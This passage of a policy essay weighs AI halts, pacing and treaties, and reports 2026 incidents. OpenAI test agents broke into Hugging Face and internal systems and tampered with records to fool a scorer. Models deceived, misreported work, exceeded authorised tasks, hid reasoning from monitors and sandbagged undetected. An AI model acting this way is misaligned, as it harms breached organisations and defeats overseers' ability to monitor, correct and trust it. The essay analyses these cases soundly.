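| 10–13 July | Agents obtain access to Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw the behaviour more than seven weeks before the company began to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the investigation on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face noticed the intruders first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

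The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach took months to become public. Meta said one of its models had also hacked a real system. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after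 security overhaul* (2026).

### Why both sides claim the incidents

Someone with the moderate-risk view can regard the break-in as AI's equivalent of the two Comet crashes of 1954, though much less harmful. Those crashes killed 56 people, while nobody appears to have been hurt at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

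OpenAI also found causes that look like ordinary engineering mistakes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. In an earlier training run, some had received rewards for getting answers by forbidden routes, which may have taught them to try such routes again. Developers can remove impossible tasks, give agents a way to decline them, and stop rewarding cheating. OpenAI has since invested in alignment training, stricter isolation and much more monitoring.

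People who want stronger caution reply that OpenAI's safeguards had failed and that the harm was small mainly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. If they had been trying to destroy Hugging Face's data, it is hard to see how OpenAI would have stopped them, since it didn't yet know they were there. The agents also didn't misunderstand their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it because of the goal. Gyges is right that models now understand what people mean, but that didn't make these agents comply. The break-in also happened at one of the few companies Gyges would have everyone watch, while its own staff were watching.

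OpenAI's first fixes weren't enough either. After July it cut many of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for technical purposes. In September a research model got out anyway and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training and used other agents to attack its defences. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access.

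Removing access altogether is a much stronger fix, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the other repairs are sound. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

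The Comet's first repairs failed because engineers hadn't found the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of AI incidents to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would address the underlying cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

Both sides have the facts right, but they answer different questions. The low damage suggests that agents with this ability and goal don't yet endanger millions of people. The missed warnings show how slowly a leading developer corrected a fault its own employees had seen, which matters more to anyone relying on faults being corrected. Later incidents may also be harder to notice. The agents in July tried to tamper with the records of their work to fool an automated scorer, and some people who studied the incident fear that more capable agents will do the same to fool human investigators.

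### The model OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI found problems in a model before releasing it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that after internal tests, the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorized, without checking first.

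OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. No law required the decision, which OpenAI announced a day before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic released a new model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The commercial incentive probably helped, since GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle long tasks with little supervision, and an agent that misreports its work does that badly.

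But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations. Alignment can get worse from one version to the next, even at a company working hard on it. Jain also said safety and alignment involved a "trade-off". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had made the model less "lazy". Customers want an agent that carries on when work gets difficult, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent too.

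Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and had released Astra 6.2 by late November. If the faults were gone, developers had found and fixed a serious problem in about two months. But training a model until it passes a test may either remove the fault or only teach the model not to show it, and the test score would look the same in both cases.

### What tests and monitors miss

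Investigators could trust their tests of the Comet's fuselage because metal cracks the same way in a tank as in flight. An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which GPT-6 Astra could do about half the time. Rodriguez says the model's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Rodriguez says Astra wrote much less of it when told someone was reading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly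 on tests without being detected, and sometimes it also carried out sabotage undetected.

OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that the model hides coded messages in its reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. By OpenAI's other measures, Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

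Having half as many flags is reassuring only if the monitors still catch about as large a share of the misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors flagged 80 cases, then flagged 40 for Astra. If they still catch 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times, but if they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. Astra may well be better than Sol, since OpenAI's tests also found that it respects security limits more reliably, but the drop in flags isn't enough to establish this.

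The corrections made after July depended heavily on reading what agents were thinking. The agents wrote down their plans, so OpenAI could reconstruct what had happened and improve its monitors. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers also relied on readable reasoning. If models reveal less of their reasoning as they become more capable, developers will find it hardest to notice faults in the systems where faults matter most. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check alignment other than reading the chain of thought. Belrose and Pope's argument implies that researchers should examine the numbers inside the model directly. This would help a great deal, but researchers do not know how to interpret those numbers reliably.

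### Keeping pace with capability

When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The case for correcting AI along the way depends on safety work keeping up with capabilities. Developers can build the next model before fixing every fault, but they need to fix the serious ones before a model is capable enough for those faults to cause a catastrophe.

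Suppose a serious fault takes four months to find, understand and repair, and a new generation of models arrives every six months. Developers then fix the fault two months before the next generation arrives. Now suppose AI makes building new models ten times as fast but correcting them only twice as fast. A new generation would arrive about every 18 days and each repair would take two months, so three more generations would appear before developers had fixed the fault in the first.

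If AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, developers keep their lead. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help build their own successors. The August experiment suggests that they can when a fault is easy to measure and half an hour of training is enough to test a fix. But AI can't shorten every step. If one of the four months is spent watching how an agent behaves over long tasks, a repair will take at least a month however fast the other work becomes.

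Recursive self-improvement could undermine the argument by speeding up capability gains far more than the work of finding and fixing dangers. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, says the slowness of human research used to give researchers time between models to study each one and design better tests. He says an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 used to take three to six months, and he would expect one at least every 24 hours if AI systems did all the research. That would leave too little time to complete even a short investigation before the next model.

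Whether progress would accelerate like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI's capability doubles in 12 months, and research speed doubles each time capability does. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second will take 18 months, so progress will slow down even with AI's help. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the second will take nine months, the third will take less than seven, and progress will keep speeding up. Every later doubling would then happen within four years of the start. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow progress at some point, as Gyges's argument about energy suggests, but perhaps not before AI had become far more capable than people.

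The public evidence doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. That is a large effect, but a single speedup would become self-sustaining acceleration only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, without people adding ever more chips and staff. Amodei says AI models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he thinks they could become capable of it "in the near future".

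The pace of public releases doesn't suggest an explosion either. Hammond calculated that if the recent trend in release dates continued, a new frontier model would appear roughly every day by January 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and Astra 6.2 about 12 weeks later. But Hammond also expected companies to keep most new models private by then, so outsiders could miss the acceleration he predicts.

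This evidence supports the view that dangers can still be found and fixed in time. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because the leading companies are trying to automate the research that people still do. If self-sustaining acceleration did begin, the first clear sign might be a series of models arriving faster than anyone could test them.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to preserve a gap between models. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic's 14 days is far too short, supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, only six more generations separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended would add 12 to 18 months.

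In 2026, OpenAI took more than seven weeks after its staff first saw the agents' behaviour to recognize how serious it was. If the next such fault takes as long to recognize, a 14-day wait would end more than five weeks too early, and a 60-day wait would leave only a few days to fix it.

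## Whether a halt would reduce the danger

A halt would give developers far more than 60 days to find and fix a fault. Many of its opponents still think it would leave the world no safer, or even in more danger. In the earlier inequality, they expect p₁, the chance of catastrophe with a halt, to be close to p₀ or above it.

Nora Belrose made an early version of this case in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She also argued that it would push the development of more capable AI underground or into countries with looser rules, and would make a sudden jump in capability more likely, which could concentrate great power in a few AI systems. Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states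 must not be the first to build powerful AI.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, if campaigners demand a pause too early and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore them later. A pause that exempts national security could move AI development from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight. He calls many of these outcomes plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also says that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

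### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection is that a halt stops only the developers who obey it. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. A halt would cut this to 4%, but it would also create a 15% chance that a less careful developer, whose system would carry a 12% risk, builds its system first. The overall risk would then be 5.2%, slightly higher than without the halt.

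How long a country can safely stop alone depends on how quickly others catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, they think the next country would need perhaps a couple of years.

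The economist Gan (2026) uses a longer figure in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a rival six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that stops. The rival advances mostly by picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. The one-year figure is a judgment Gan took from the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

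A short halt by one country could still be worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If the rival also pauses, it falls only to 27%.

But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely completes its most advanced system, perhaps because that country then protects the rest. On that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the second country instead completes its own system, with weaker safety research, the chance is 79%. A halt therefore achieves little if only one country learns from it and the other later repeats the dangerous work.

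China's cooperation is also doubtful because officials who share the Global Times' view that Amodei wants to hold back Chinese technology have little reason to join a halt designed by Americans. They might still want a halt if they feared losing control of AI themselves.

### When stopping is in a country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether continuing is a country's best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. People often assume that each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

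In one model, two countries choose whether to race or pause. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses takes no risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs each country C. Suppose the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is about 0.57 if C is 1, so the country races, and about 0.45 if C is 2, so it pauses.

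This table, calculated from their formulas, shows how large C must be before two equally capable countries would pause.

| Assumption | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C lies between a row's two numbers, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. Inspections could determine which happens. If C is 10, both countries should pause even without an agreement, and many people would consider extinction more than ten times as bad as winning is good.

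A joint pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause or both race, the trailing country will join a pause only when C is at least 3.6. If C is 3, the leader pauses and the trailing country races.

The paper's most doubtful assumption is that pausing removes all the danger and still lets a country go on to win. A pause like that is closer to very careful development than to a halt. If pausing left some of the danger, C would have to be larger before countries chose to pause. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

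In practice, the important factor is how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, is an exception.

### A treaty and its inspectors

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China, which would try to persuade every other country to join. It would limit the number of calculations used to train a system. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training new models with as many calculations as some older ones used. People could keep using existing models.

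Inspectors would mainly watch chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

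The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods reduce the calculations needed to train a system of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of calculations needed by a factor of seven.

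This part of the treaty is harder to enforce, since people can develop some ideas without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work by other means.

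Bostrom fears that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a global ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold unprecedented power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of nuclear research.

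Their reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close. It won't convince someone who expects AI to spread slowly through many competing companies, because on that view the treaty would concentrate power that would otherwise stay dispersed. The risk of abuse also depends on details such as who can order an inspection and whether a court can overrule that order.

Such a treaty would at least make it harder for work to move to less careful developers. A small group might hide 16 chips, but hiding thousands, along with their electricity supply, is much harder. Governments are better able to hide them. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, and give this as a reason to act before they do. They admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

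### How long an agreement could hold

The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan uses his scenario to ask whether such an agreement could last. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can advance.

At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first, but not a year later.

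Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering a cheat in time, which restarts the race, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping to the pause. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is not very reassuring if the danger is extinction.

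As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspections have to find cheating faster, which makes them more expensive. After about 19 months in this example, they would cost the countries more than they gain by cooperating. Doubling the expense makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Halving the expense extends it to nearly 32 months, which is still far short of five years.

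Gan says some of the values he gives each country aren't based on evidence, so nobody should treat the 19 months as a forecast. In his scenario, the trailing country cheats but still loses the race, because the leader restarts and finishes first. Cheating helps only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance to an army. The numbers are less convincing than the general problem that a pause becomes harder to police if chips keep accumulating.

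Governments could solve this by limiting chips as well. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose not to propose dismantling them because people would lose access to today's AI.

### What piles up during a halt

The chips that accumulate during a halt also matter when it ends. Belrose and Bostrom worry about this compute overhang because developers would return with much more computing power than they had before, and capabilities may jump before anyone has adapted.

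In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan describes a scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, and computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, a company has four times as much computing power, which makes its research twice as fast. By his formulas, a year's pause at the start delays the final system by only about five months.

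He then takes the least favourable case, in which safety researchers learn nothing. If computing power didn't grow, such a pause could only increase the risk, because people would spend an extra year exposed to an existing system. But if computing power grows, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points.

This happens because, in his scenario, a system in use might cause a catastrophe in any month, and training a more capable one carries a separate risk. An early pause adds a year with a fairly harmless system. The company then moves through the later, most dangerous stages more quickly, so people are exposed to each system for less time. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk, because the system is already dangerous during the extra year.

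The result depends on the assumption that training is equally dangerous however fast capabilities rise. A sudden jump seems likely to be more dangerous than a gradual rise, since developers would have less time to notice and repair faults. If so, an overhang could cancel the benefit of a pause or make the pause harmful. The result is therefore weak evidence that an overhang is harmless, though it shows that a pause followed by faster progress isn't always worse than no pause.

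What researchers learn makes a much bigger difference. In Gan's scenario, if the company pauses for a year near the start and moves the computing power it was using for capability research into safety research, the risk falls from 75% to 20%. This result depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

Gan's scenario also gives less support to late pauses than Bostrom does. Bostrom favours waiting until researchers have a very capable system to study. In Gan's scenario, pausing at the beginning is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. Starting the pause around month nine is better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final systems.

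### Whether a halt would end

Some opponents accept a short pause in principle but think it would never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. Whenever a pause was about to end, officials could find the immediate danger more vivid than the distant benefits and extend the pause. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about an international body with wide discretion over timing.

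A permanent halt would be an enormous loss if AI could greatly extend people's lives. In the simplest version of Bostrom's life-expectancy model, living people would lose nearly as much from a permanent halt as from extinction, because they would miss almost all of the extra 1,400 years of life AI could give them. A halt with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. For someone who expects smaller benefits from AI, a smaller reduction would be enough.

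This objection is in some tension with the claim that rivals would cheat. If an agreement is likely to collapse within two years, it is unlikely to last forever. Either outcome is possible, but they can't both be highly probable. Scher and colleagues worry more about collapse. They want their treaty to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but acknowledge that leaders may eventually fear a secret project more than they fear ending the treaty.

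Whether a halt would reduce the danger depends heavily on the conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. These are sensible, but officials could always say the record was too short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses other tests, including an absence of AI-related incidents. That would be a poor test on its own, because a lack of incidents with old models is weak evidence that the next ones would be safe.

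A fixed term forces governments to decide. The same paper compares an AI agreement with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which had a 15-year term. But the term may end before researchers have solved the problem.

Some past halts ended within months, while others lasted decades. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force fifty years later.

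### Pauses on record

The DNA moratorium is an encouraging precedent. It was voluntary, it lasted about seven months, and scientists used the time to work out safety rules. But the field was small and mostly academic, and nobody stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting.

The pause in nuclear testing is a closer parallel to halting a race between rival powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. France, which hadn't joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, including the most powerful nuclear explosion ever, and the United States soon followed. The pause broke down as people fear an unverified pause would, but it had lasted nearly three years. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.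 This was easier to verify than a full ban because they could detect most explosions elsewhere from a distance.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter. The first lasted two weeks in August. The second began in September and was over by late October, and OpenAI spent it on the security repairs described earlier. The company still released a new model in late November, so the interruption wasn't ruinous.

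This is good evidence that a company can use a few weeks to improve security, but it is little help in judging a halt of several years. The pauses were too short to test whether rivals would pull ahead, and OpenAI was fixing known weaknesses rather than working out how to align much more capable systems. METR and Redwood Research found in October that even the security work wasn't finished.

### Slowing down instead

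Amodei proposes pacing development instead. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, developers would have to pass safety checks as their systems became more capable, and companies would wait the 60 to 90 days described earlier. Supporters hope this would provide much of a halt's benefit without giving up the lead.

A leading developer may be able to stay ahead at a slower pace than people suppose. Gan finds that a leader could stay in front of a rival with 0.9% of its computing power devoted to capability research, instead of the usual 50%. At 0.5%, the rival would overtake it after about 20 months. The 0.9% figure depends on his assumption that the rival relies mainly on the leader's methods. If the rival were more independent, the leader would have to move faster.

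A company could become safer without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while capabilities advance on schedule. Over the 18 months, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting estimate is lower. Pausing for a year and spending the freed computing power on safety would reduce the 75% risk to about 20%, so a halt has a large advantage if rivals don't use the year to overtake the company.

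The AI Futures Project has suggested stronger forms of pacing. One would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. Another would bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research, a longer version of Amodei's wait. A third would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and cap it at 1% a month.

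These rules don't always reduce the danger. Gan tests a much longer delay of 21 months on the models used for research. If researchers learn nothing from safety research, the delay increases the risk by nearly 17 percentage points, because progress slows most when systems are already dangerous. Under other assumptions, the delay lowers the risk by as much as 36 points. A 90-day wait would presumably have smaller effects in either direction.

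Rivalry is a problem for pacing too. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk limit or a delay on research models makes the leader's work safer but increases the risk to the world if the other country keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader near the end, when the rival can catch up, with a very capable system but weaker safety research. Amodei therefore needs other countries to accept some limits, even if they don't stop.

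People who want a halt think pacing is too weak. Under a limit of 1% a month, if three companies each ran that risk for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. A tighter limit could take too long to meet. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous to satisfy a limit of roughly 1.6% a month for each company. This takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is only half as productive as he assumes, it takes 34 months. The leader can take at most 30 without being delayed by more than a year, the most its lead allows, so no schedule can then meet the risk limit and also protect the lead.

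Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a company may discover only after training a system that it should have stopped. A waiting period doesn't solve this if the company can continue when it ends, even if nobody has fixed the fault. A safety check is stronger because a company that fails it can't continue. But if the standard is high and no developer knows how to meet it, the check becomes a moratorium for every developer.
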